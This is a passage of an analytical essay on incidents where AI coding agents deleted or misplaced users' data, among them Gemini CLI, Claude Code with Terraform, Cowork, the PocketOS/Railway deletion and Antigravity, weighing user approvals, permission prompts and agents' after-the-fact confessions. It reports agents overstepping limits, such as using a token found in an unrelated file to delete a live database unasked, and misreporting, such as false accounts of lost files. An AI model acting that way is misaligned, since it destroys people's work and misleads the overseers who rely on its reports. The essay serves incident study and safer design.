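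This is a guess and would need testing on the July 2025 version of the program. A user of the code editor Cursor reported a similar fault in July 2026, in *[Windows] Agent Shell*. According to the report, a backslash beside a quotation mark had redirected a delete command to the root of a drive, where it made about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The agent concluded that its clean-up had failed, even though the error output already listed folders it should never have touched.

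### Whether to ask a model what went wrong

Gupta's experience is relevant to an argument between other commenters in the same thread. One asked why anybody would question an agent about its own behaviour, since it can only play the part of a person explaining a mistake. Another, gpm, replied that the model can at least read the record of the session. Some tools don't show that record to the user, and even when they do, a model can read it much faster than the user can. It may spot that the harness cut off some output or failed to report an error. A third commenter suggested, as a test, giving a model an invented history and asking why it did those things, and predicted that the model would explain them just as fluently.

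gpm's argument has some merit, but it depends on the record containing the answer. Gupta's record contained the commands and their output, but apparently nothing that showed the new folder's actual location. Gemini and Claude could have read every line correctly and still not known where the files were. They needed to recommend searching the drive, but the analysis offered a cause instead.

Believing the false account, Gupta filed a bug report about data loss and wrote that he was ready to pay for Claude because he wanted "an AI that doesn't accidentally delete my files". With a true account, such as "I moved your files, but I can't tell where they went", he would probably have looked for them first. The mistake did him little harm because he didn't need the files, but someone who did might have spent days rebuilding work that was still on the same disk.

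### How a read-back check would have helped

Gupta also wrote that the agent should have looked for the new folder before moving anything into it, and WinBuzzer repeats this advice. The advice holds even though the accompanying diagnosis was probably wrong. If the agent had listed the contents of the desktop after running `mkdir`, it would have seen that the folder wasn't there, whether because the command had failed or because it had created the folder under C:\. If it had then stopped, every file would have stayed in place.

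The check has to be independent of the step it is checking. If the agent had run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which lists a folder's contents, it would have reused the same quoted path. If Windows was misreading that path, the command would have found the folder in C:\ and the check would have passed. Listing the desktop and looking for the folder's name is safer, as is printing the folder's full path. A bug report about Cursor, *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, describes a similar problem. The tool ran commands in one folder while the footer of its output named another, and the user discovered this only by separately checking the shell's current folder.

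Gemini CLI made the check awkward. Google's *File management with Gemini CLI* recommends verifying a change by reading the file again, which is easy inside the project directory. But the agent's listing tool couldn't reach the desktop, so the agent would have had to check with a shell command instead. A more sensible harness would stop an agent from moving files anywhere its listing tool can't reach.

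A second check, on the files themselves, would guard against the overwriting that Gupta feared. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Cursor user describes a renaming script, written for bash but run in zsh, that overwrote hundreds of files. The user complained that the agent had not compared the number of files before and after, or looked for duplicate names among the targets. The search for duplicates is more valuable because the agent can do it before running the script, while a count taken afterwards only reveals the loss.

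Some readers preferred to change the command. One commenter on Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* recommended ending the destination with a backslash, which tells Windows that it must be a folder. In fireattack's test, moving files this way to a missing folder produced an error and moved nothing. This is a good habit for a person typing commands, but it wouldn't have helped Gupta if the folder existed in the wrong place. The Cursor user who lost much of a drive would also have reason to be wary of it, because the faulty command in that case had a backslash just before its closing quotation mark.

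Gupta in effect carried out a read-back check when he looked at his desktop and saw that something was wrong, although the agent had reported success. Unfortunately, he then asked the agent what had happened and believed its answer.

### How the explanation became the record

The coverage mostly omitted Gupta's warning that he had relied on AI and wanted an expert to check the analysis. WinBuzzer wrote that "all other data was permanently deleted" and presented the renaming theory as an explanation of how Windows works. In the extract Slashdot carried, *Ars Technica* also stated as fact that each move had overwritten the previous file. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* also reproduced Mashable's version, which instead attributed the claim to the blog post.

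The AI Incident Database based its entry on a single news report, from WinBuzzer. The entry uses words such as "reported" and "allegedly", but it attributes the loss to overwriting and contains no correction. Its editor's note links to the bug report where, according to suttontom, Gupta withdrew the claim. A year later the database still used the wording "permanently deleted" on its page for *Gemini CLI*. The OECD's incident monitor refers to "irreversible data loss" in an entry labeled "AI generated", so a model was now repeating a story that had passed from AI models to a blogger and then to reporters.

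In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the agent deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" because it was named after a competitor's product. The user admits that the machine belonged to someone else, and the folder name suggests that the post retells Gupta's case with a motive added. The user had also asked Gemini about it, and Gemini denied any rivalry but still explained the supposed bug.

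Anyone who counts destructive incidents from these databases will probably include one in which no file was destroyed. The entries are still evidence of a failure, because an agent did send a user's files to the wrong place and then tell him they were gone. But a researcher who accepted the stated cause would look for a fix in how agents handle failed `mkdir` commands, and might never examine how the harness passes file paths to Windows.

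### Google's response

Google had not answered Mashable's questions when the article appeared, and no published statement from the company about Gupta's session is known. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) mentions "urgent patches", but these were most likely for an unrelated security hole, described in the same entry, through which attackers could steal data. Gupta's quoted reply doesn't identify amensel as a Google employee. Gupta thought the bug was "still valid from a user experience perspective" but much less serious.

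One of the protections Gupta could have turned on in Gemini CLI was a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach. A Hacker News commenter argued that a sandbox would have made no difference because the deletion took place inside the project directory, but that argument relied on the mistaken diagnosis. If the files went to C:\, a sandbox that confined commands to the project directory would have blocked the move. Gupta advised other users, through Mashable, to keep such tools in a sandbox.

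Google also documents checkpoints, which are saved states that a user can return to with the command `/restore`. They are off by default, so they offer little to a newcomer who hasn't read about them. They also might not have covered this move because, according to the documentation, each checkpoint is named after a single file that a tool was about to change.

Google may since have replaced Gemini CLI. In *Antigravity CLI /skills menu fails to list skills on Windows using Junctions*, a user on Google's forum mentions a recommendation to switch to a newer tool, Antigravity CLI, and complains that it displays too little information.

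## Cases where a person accepted the agent's own proposal

On 26 February 2026 Claude Code deleted the live database of an online course platform. It had first told the owner, Alexey Grigorev, which destructive command it planned to run and why. He thought the reason made sense and let it proceed, not knowing that the command now covered his live systems. By contrast, Jason Lemkin had no chance to consider the Replit agent's plan beforehand, and Anuraag Gupta had himself asked for the move that misplaced his files.

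Grigorev was experienced. He teaches the tool that caused the damage, and he founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses in data engineering and machine learning have drawn more than 100,000 sign-ups.

### How Terraform decides what to delete

That tool, Terraform, creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases from a written description of them. It keeps a record of the resources it manages, called a state file. The command `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file, so it can remove a few test servers or a company's whole service, depending on which state file Terraform is using.

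In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes adding a new website to the Terraform project that already ran a course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He was also working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing systems, so it planned to build them all again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Claude Code was already creating them by the time he noticed. He interrupted to ask why, and after the agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of anything existing, he cancelled the job.

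The agent's accounts had been accurate so far. Its warning about mixing the projects hadn't changed his mind, though its explanation of the missing record had helped him understand the problem. Having an accurate account evidently didn't ensure that he would decide carefully, but he did react when he saw that something was wrong.

### The proposal to run `terraform destroy`

Grigorev now needed to remove some duplicate resources. He told the agent to identify them with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him a list first. Neither account mentions him seeing a list. The agent reported that it had found the duplicates and was deleting them.

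Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied it to his laptop and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The deletions hadn't finished, though he thought they had. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the one on the laptop without Grigorev noticing.

The agent then said that it couldn't finish the job with its current approach. According to his post, it said, "I will do a terraform destroy." It explained that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler".

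This would have been good advice an hour earlier, when the laptop's own state file should have listed only what Terraform had created that evening. The command would then have removed the duplicates and left the course platform alone. But Terraform would now read the old file, which listed the course platform and probably didn't list the duplicates, so the agent's reason for using Terraform no longer applied.

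The command deleted the database, the private network around it, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

The proposal looks like a mistake rather than a lie. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so its record of the session probably showed the swap, but nothing published suggests that it recognised the consequence and concealed it. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent correctly told him it was gone, whereas the Replit agent's claim about rollback and Gemini's claim about the lost files were false.

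Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake led to the duplicates that needed cleaning up, but the destroy command could affect the live database only because the state files were later swapped.

### Whether Grigorev said yes

Grigorev's two accounts differ on whether the agent announced its plan or suggested it. In the post, the agent states what it will do, and Grigorev writes that he "didn't stop the agent". In the interview, the agent suggests, "how about I just run terraform destroy?", and he recalls thinking, "Let's nuke it." Rootly's summary calls this a command "he approved", but in the interview he says only that he saw it and didn't stop it.

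He had also been running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts. If that mode was still on, the agent didn't need his answer to proceed. He had given standing permission, and he then went along with a specific proposal, perhaps without saying yes to it. The post is probably the more reliable source for the wording, since it appeared within about a week of the deletion.

The prompts would have given him as long as he liked to decide, but they were off, so he had only the time between the agent's message and the deletion of the database, which may have been seconds. Even so, he would very probably have intervened if the agent had told him that the command would delete the course platform. He had already stopped the agent once that evening over an unexpected number, and he later said he had expressly put production off limits.

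### What he could have checked

Grigorev could have run `terraform state list`, which prints the name of everything in the state file and usually takes seconds. By default, `terraform destroy` also lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". That list comes from the state file and the cloud provider, so it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions. But Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, and Terraform's auto-approve option skips the confirmation.

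The list would have been long and would have included a database he knew he hadn't created that evening. But he had little reason to ask for the list. As far as he knew, the state file contained only duplicates, and nothing in the agent's message indicated that anything had changed. He says in the interview that his mistake was mentioning the archive before checking that the clean-up had finished.

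Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* presents the case as an example of "improper supervision". In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) on Hacker News, the commenter grizmaldi argued that the whole point of having two steps is to read the plan before applying it. Grigorev mostly agreed with his critics, writing that the incident was his fault and that delegating Terraform commands to the agent had removed "the last safety layer".

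grizmaldi's criticism is fair, but it concerns the earlier `apply`, which had only created duplicates. The equivalent criticism of the deletion is that he should have insisted on seeing the list before letting the agent destroy anything. He had asked for one when the agent was deleting resources singly, and he apparently didn't ask again when it proposed to delete them all together.

The agent explained why Terraform was a convenient way to delete things but not what Terraform would delete. Grigorev says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run destroy, because he knows "exactly what that does". But he didn't know about the swap, so his expertise didn't help. It was careless to run an agent without prompts on a project that contained live data, but the proposal would have sounded reasonable to most people who knew only what he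 knew.

Terraform can list most of its effects in advance, so it is a partial exception to the gap that Zhong and colleagues describe in permission prompts. Other kinds of work have no such list. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but was based on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

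### How the data came back

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because Amazon made a backup of the database at 2 a.m. every night. Then he found that deleting the database had deleted its backups too. Around midnight he moved to a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill, and support answered in about 40 minutes. Amazon still had a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account.

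Amazon restored the course data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion. The agent's proposal caused a day's outage and a higher bill, but no lasting data loss. The user could not have counted on that outcome when he let the command run.

He has since stopped agents from running Terraform commands and now reviews every plan himself. He also turned on deletion protection, which prevents Amazon from deleting the database until somebody turns it off. That would probably have saved the database that night, even though he believed the agent. He also keeps independent backups, having learned that the automatic ones can be deleted with the database.

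### The family photographs

Nick Davidov, co-founder of the venture capital fund DVC, gave an agent permission to delete some temporary files, and it deleted 15 years of family photographs. His permission seems to have covered a different deletion, though news reports tend to connect the two events.

Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. In dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, he says that it asked to delete temporary Office files, that he agreed, and that it told him soon afterwards that something had gone wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the loss to 7 February 2026 and treats it as an allegation.

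Davidov's post says that the agent "tried renaming and accidentally deleted a folder". This matches the agent's message in a screenshot that Landymore quotes in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, which says that the agent's script ran a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* quotes Davidov's post but reports that the agent deleted the photographs "instead of" the temporary files, as though it had carried out the approved deletion on the wrong target.

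There were therefore probably two deletions, or at least two planned ones, and Davidov had agreed only to the harmless one. None of the reports shows the agent asking about the photo folder. Davidov had given it permission to reorganise the desktop, but nobody would expect that to cover deleting the photographs.

His yes may still have mattered if Cowork treated it as permission to delete anything in the folder he had shared. In that case, Cowork would have asked only about temporary files but gained permission to delete much more, and it would have had to tell him this for the request to be accurate. The reports don't show whether this happened.

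They also don't explain how a script could treat a full folder as empty. By default, Macs treat capital and small letters in folder names as the same. If the script was supposed to create a new folder called `Photos` and then remove an old one called `photos`, both names would have referred to the same folder. This is only a guess, but it would fit Davidov's remark about renaming.

It is hard to see what Davidov could have checked when the agent asked, though Landymore's headline calls him "blundering". He would have learned nothing about the script by inspecting every temporary file on the list. He had no backup because Time Machine, Apple's backup program, wasn't set up on his wife's computer. The deletion bypassed the Trash, and iCloud had already copied the change. Apple's support staff eventually directed him to an iCloud function that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and it restored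 tens of thousands of them.

Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely* recommends keeping the agent away from files with sensitive information, "like financial documents". A user could follow that advice and still share a folder of holiday pictures. Davidov's own rule, not to let the agent touch anything "hard to repair", would have kept the agent out of that folder.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee, not an agent, made a harmful change. The Information reported that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

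The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. For nearly two hours, staff without authorisation could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company said nobody had mishandled user data.

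The agent hadn't asked the engineer about posting the answer, but the employee on the forum received a specific recommendation and chose to follow it. The agent changed nothing on the affected systems, so it contributed to the exposure only through its advice. With correct advice, the employee would presumably have acted differently.

Meta hasn't published the advice or the change the employee made, so outsiders can't compare them or work out how long a check would have taken.

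Meta argued that the employee should have been more careful. A spokesperson told The Verge, as reported in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), that a footer identified the author as a bot and that the employee's own reply showed they knew this. The spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". Futurism describes this as shifting the blame to human error.

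The footer is a weak defence, because it warns readers about the whole answer without indicating which part is wrong. The point about having "known better" is even weaker, since the employee had gone to the forum with a question. The point about other checks is stronger, because a change that could expose sensitive data probably deserved a second person's review, whether the advice came from an agent or a colleague. But the employee may have thought this had already happened, since a colleague had put the question to the agent and could have been expected to read the answer before it appeared.

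### What users preserve in bug reports

A bug report could show what a user accepted if it included the request, the agent's description of its proposal and the user's reply. Such reports are hard to find. People tend to post the apology the agent wrote after the damage and leave out the message they saw beforehand.

A report about Claude Code from October 2025 comes fairly close to this kind of case. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts how the developer Mike Wolak lost every file his account owned when the agent ran a delete command from the top of the file system. He had left the permission prompts on, but Docker writes that the permission system didn't detect how far the command would reach "before the user approved it".

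If so, Wolak approved a command without seeing what it would delete. But *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* states that his log preserved the command's output and not the command itself, so nobody can compare what he saw with what ran, or rule out that a saved "don't ask again" rule approved the command automatically. Docker also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells the sandbox that its article recommends.

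Docker also describes a report in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the command targeted everything the user had stored there. The command would have appeared to match an accurate description of the aim, such as "Delete the stray `~` folder". An experienced user might have spotted the problem quickly, but a beginner would have needed to know to ask about it. Docker doesn't say whether this user saw an approval prompt.

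One user did report giving approval, in a Cursor forum post titled *Bug? that deleted all my files from macbook*. The user was playing chess in a browser while the agent worked, and almost ten pop-ups appeared asking for access to the Downloads folder, the Documents folder and other places. The user mostly clicked "allow", assuming that a recent update had caused them. The pop-ups didn't mention deletion, and the user had to guess the reason for them, but could have quickly opened Cursor to see what the agent was doing.

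In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, by contrast, the user asked for a proposal but had no chance to refuse it. The user asked whether any changes were "not needed and can be deleted now", and the agent treated the question as an instruction and deleted a 16 MB copy of a database.

An agent's apology is weak evidence that it proposed an action when the proposal itself is missing from the record. In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, an agent that had reset a database wrote, "I should never have suggested destroying your work." The agent may have proposed the reset and the user agreed, or the apology may be a stock phrase. The thread contains no proposal or approval. The user says that the agent had done this once before and that standing instructions prohibited it.

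In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that deleted a whole web application while trying to remove one conflicting folder. The agent said the delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. The post doesn't indicate that Saw_Moe approved the command or was watching it run. If Saw_Moe had approved the removal of one small folder and was watching, that was plenty of time to become suspicious and stop the command.

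Other users often assume that a person approved an agent's action when nobody has documented an approval. When a user posted *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* on the same forum, another member asked, "why did you approve the model to delete a file?" and then asked whether the user had set everything to proceed automatically. If so, the user may never have seen a request to delete that file, and the fault lay in the earlier choice of settings.

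### A consent step that relies on the agent

Prisma, which makes database software, has added a consent step for coding agents. When an agent tries to force a database reset, Prisma's tool blocks the command. The agent must then explain the action, warn that it irreversibly destroys all data, confirm whether the database is for development or production, and ask for the user's explicit consent.

The warning about data loss is useful because it applies to every reset, whatever the agent assumes about the database. It would alert a user who thought the command made only a small repair. It would be less help to someone in Grigorev's position, who expected a deletion but was mistaken about what it covered. If the agent wrongly described a live database as a test copy, that user could read the whole warning and still agree. The agent then records the consent itself by setting a variable before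 it runs the command again, and that variable doesn't show whether the description was correct.

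## Cases where the agent acted without asking

On 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Two months earlier Alexey Grigorev had lost a database in much the same way, but he had read the agent's reason for proposing the deletion and thought it made sense. The Cursor agent apparently didn't tell Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, or anyone else what it was about to do, so a misleading proposal can't have caused his loss.

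### Nine seconds at PocketOS

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups attached to the volume were gone.

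The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion almost certainly happened on 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and on the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. Crane wrote on 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and in the same post he referred to 23 April as the day before the incident. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on Saturday 25 April by referring to Sunday as the day after the incident.

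### Why Railway's system allowed it

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program deleted one through the API, Railway's interface for automated requests, the deletion was immediate. In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab calls the API route a legacy one and says that automated scripts had always relied on requests taking effect without confirmation.

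The difference had already affected at least one person. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, a customer reported that on 13 April they deleted the volume with the live data by mistake. A Railway employee replied that the API call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, as the API documentation noted. But in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News discussion that Crane started as jeremyccrane, a commenter quoted a passage from another page of the documentation. It promised that customers could restore a deleted volume for 48 hours and made no exception for the API.

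Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says he created it only to add and remove web addresses, that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave too much access. Both may be right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act and don't restrict it to certain actions, as Crane wanted. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token confined to the live environment might still have been able to delete its database.

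Many Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, and some were annoyed that he never blamed himself in his long post. They have a point about the backups. He relied on copies held by the same company as the original, and he would have been just as exposed if an employee had deleted the volume by accident. Their complaint about the token is a little too harsh, because he didn't know what it could do, though a cautious developer would have kept any key to the hosting service out of the agent's reach.

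### How the data came back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. It could, because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the old API route had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the website.

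On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored it 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, but the whole wait was two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane had contacted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and says Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

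Crane spent a weekend believing something false about his data, but he got it from Railway's documentation, not from the agent. The documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the website seemed to confirm it. People at the hosting company were also unsure, or wrong, about what they could restore. An employee called the 13 April deletion permanent, but two weeks later Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same API call.

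Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested using text message or email. Some commenters found the idea of confirmation silly, since no person is at the keyboard for an API request and an agent would simply answer yes. Confirming by text or email would prevent this as long as the agent couldn't read the messages. The delay is simpler and doesn't require anyone to judge a request correctly, but somebody has to notice the loss within two days.

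Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. One commenter, momento, reported asking it to enlarge a database volume. The agent replied that it had done so and that the changes were ready to deploy, and momento then found the data gone. Nobody has confirmed this story. If it is accurate, the review step was little use, because the change was described as a resize.

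### Whether Crane had given permission

According to a commenter called wk_end, Cursor normally asks before it runs an outside command, but a user can turn this off by clicking "Always Allow". Crane doesn't say in his post whether he clicked it. If he did, he gave standing permission for commands in general, though he would hardly have expected it to cover deleting his company's data during a test.

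In another copy of the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called vasco says that Crane wrote on X that the agent was in Plan Mode, which is supposed to let it prepare a plan without carrying it out. vasco thought Crane must be lying, but an agent in that mode could have sent the request. A user who complained to Cursor about a different incident, in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, was told that only written instructions to the model restrict shell commands in Plan Mode, with no block in the harness. The claim about Crane's setting is still second-hand, so it is weak evidence.

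Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. "Granted" is misleading, because the agent had found the token in an unrelated file. Leaving a token where an agent can read it makes an action possible without authorizing it.

If the agent had asked first, the word `volumeDelete` in the command would probably have made Crane pause, since nothing in the task called for deleting a disk. But the command identified the disk only by a string beginning `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't reveal whether the disk belongs to the test system or the live one. The agent later claimed it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system. If that is true, any description it gave Crane would have contained the same error, and he might well have agreed to delete what he took for a test disk. Being asked would have improved his chances of preventing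 the deletion, but he could still have ended up in Grigorev's position.

### Two drives deleted by Google Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a programming tool built around agents, in November 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, on 27 November Antigravity deleted the whole D: drive of a user who had wanted it to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who was building a small program to sort his photographs. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and his attempts to recover the files largely failed, but most of his work was also on another drive.

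Here the user had clearly given standing permission. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that he was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. When other users criticised him for this, he answered that if the mode could lead to even one such mistake, "the only option should be OFF".

In the frontpage copy of a Hacker News thread on the case, one commenter had no sympathy for him, because Turbo mode isn't the default and the tool states that it runs commands automatically. Another objected that this doesn't warn people that it can delete an entire drive. That objection seems right to me in the case of a designer with little command-line experience, who may not realize that "runs terminal commands" implies any danger. A plainer warning might have changed his choice of mode, which mattered because the agent then ran the command without asking him.

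The second case is less clear. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July 2026. The user had been downloading scientific journals in bulk and, after a minor error, told the agent to stop, delete that session's working folders and start again. The agent's delete command reached the root of the drive, and Windows stopped working.

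The user first wrote that the agent had run the command without asking for confirmation because the default settings allowed this. Another forum member replied that Antigravity asks before running commands unless someone has automated the approvals. In a later post, the user complained that the tool asks so often that people learn to click "approve". If the user clicked "approve" on this command, probably without reading it, the case doesn't belong with the others. Even a careful reader might have missed the problem, since the dangerous part of the command was a single backslash.

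### Bulk changes to files

The Cursor user who lost 883 image files had asked the agent to rename them. The agent's bash script, run in zsh, failed to copy the number from each old name into the new one, so every file got the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only one image. The agent did not touch about 250 other files in the folder, as the user had instructed.

The user didn't say whether a permission prompt appeared. In its reply, Cursor advised against running bulk renames automatically, but this was general advice and doesn't show that the user had done so. A prompt to "rename these files" would have accurately described what the agent was trying to do, and the user had already agreed to that. A dry run, which Cursor also suggested, would have been better than a prompt because it would have printed the 883 identical new names before any files moved.

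In September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files on a Windows computer through junctions, which are links between folders. This is the same danger as in the build folder example. It is unclear whether the user had approved the command or given standing permission, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when an agent acts without asking. Even an approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion if it named only the folder and not its links.

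### Checking the confessions

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its answer with a profane instruction in capitals never to guess, and admitted that it had guessed. It then quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Crane presented the statement as "the agent on the record, in writing". Other evidence supports some of the statement.

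| Claim in the confession | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| It deleted the volume through Railway's API | Railway confirms the request and the use of the token |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane agrees, but his post doesn't include the session |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system | None |
| It violated every principle it was given | Doubtful, since the rule it quotes covers only git commands |

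The third claim matters most because, if true, the deletion was a mistake about which system the disk belonged to. Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the request could support or contradict this claim, but Crane published only the explanation it gave afterwards. The agent also wrote that it should have read Railway's documentation. However, if it had found the page where Railway promises 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, it might have gone ahead with more confidence.

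A commenter called letmevoteplease tested part of the agent's explanation for the deletion of Tassos M's drive. The agent had blamed a command containing a long folder path with spaces and no quotation marks, and many people concluded that Windows had cut the path short and deleted everything on the drive. When letmevoteplease ran the same command on another drive, Windows looked for a folder called `ETSY`, the first part of the path, and then failed to find the other fragments. It didn't try to delete the drive. The incident database gives a different command, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which would delete everything on the drive. Another commenter, joeframbach, suggested that the agent had failed to delete the inner folder and moved up one level at a time until it reached the top. That is possible, but a third commenter, jeroenhd, pointed out that nobody had a transcript of the deletion itself.

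The agent's explanation of the C: drive deletion is more plausible. It said the command was `rmdir /s /q \`, which fits the damage because a lone backslash on Windows means the root of the current drive. That fit is the evidence for the explanation, since the user didn't post the internal log where the agent claimed to have found the command.

That confession was also the only one with much practical advice. In it, the agent told the user to switch off the computer at once, check OneDrive from another device and then try recovery software. This was reasonable, and the user recovered most of the files from cloud copies, but in the post he or she credited a long-standing habit of syncing them and didn't mention following the agent's steps. The agent was too confident in saying that the files were still "physically magnetic" on the disk, because many laptops have solid-state drives, which often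 erase deleted data for good.

Crane's agent offered no help with recovery, and Railway found the backups without using the agent's apology. The Cursor user got more useful advice from the company's forum reply, which listed several places where the lost images might survive and rated the chance of recovering them from the disk as "medium". Asking an agent which command it ran can still be useful, but asking why it ran the command is less useful. In the discussion of Crane's post, the commenter iainmerrick called the confession the least useful part of the story because it didn't explain the disaster or suggest how to prevent another one.

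### From confession to sabotage

Some of the press treated the PocketOS confession as evidence of intent. Landes's *‘I Violated Every Principle’* called it the first major AI "Confession of Digital Sabotage" and said the agent had explained "exactly why it screwed up". Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* compared agents to double agents "sabotaging a company from the inside". Computing wrote, less dramatically, that Cursor had chosen to ignore the safeguards and go its own way.

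The agent's confession doesn't support the claim of sabotage. Sabotage is deliberate harm, and the agent claimed to have guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. If that is true, the deletion was a blunder. The confession is also the only evidence of motive, so reporters who distrust it have no basis for calling the deletion sabotage. Those who reported sabotage accepted the agent's admission of guilt but ignored its explanation.

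Other outlets were more careful. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot. Live Science used "then confesses" in its headline, but the article said that the statement only "reads like a confession" and that such systems produce text from patterns. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that a chatbot can't confess and shouldn't be expected to assign blame accurately.

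The coverage of Tassos M's case had a less obvious version of the same problem. One article in the AI Incident Database attributes its account of the deletion to "the logs the AI itself reviewed". A reader could easily think a person had checked the logs, but the only reviewer was the agent that had deleted the drive.

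## What usage records and incident collections show about approval

Jer Crane never said whether he had clicked "Always Allow" before a Cursor agent deleted his company's database, and other users who report losses often omit this detail too. Such blanket approval is common, at least in Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or had used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate in the same post covers only the prompts that users still saw.

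Usage records cover far more sessions than any set of case reports, but they count clicks and don't show what the agent had told the user. Public incident collections sometimes include this information, but almost all the sessions in them went wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate means

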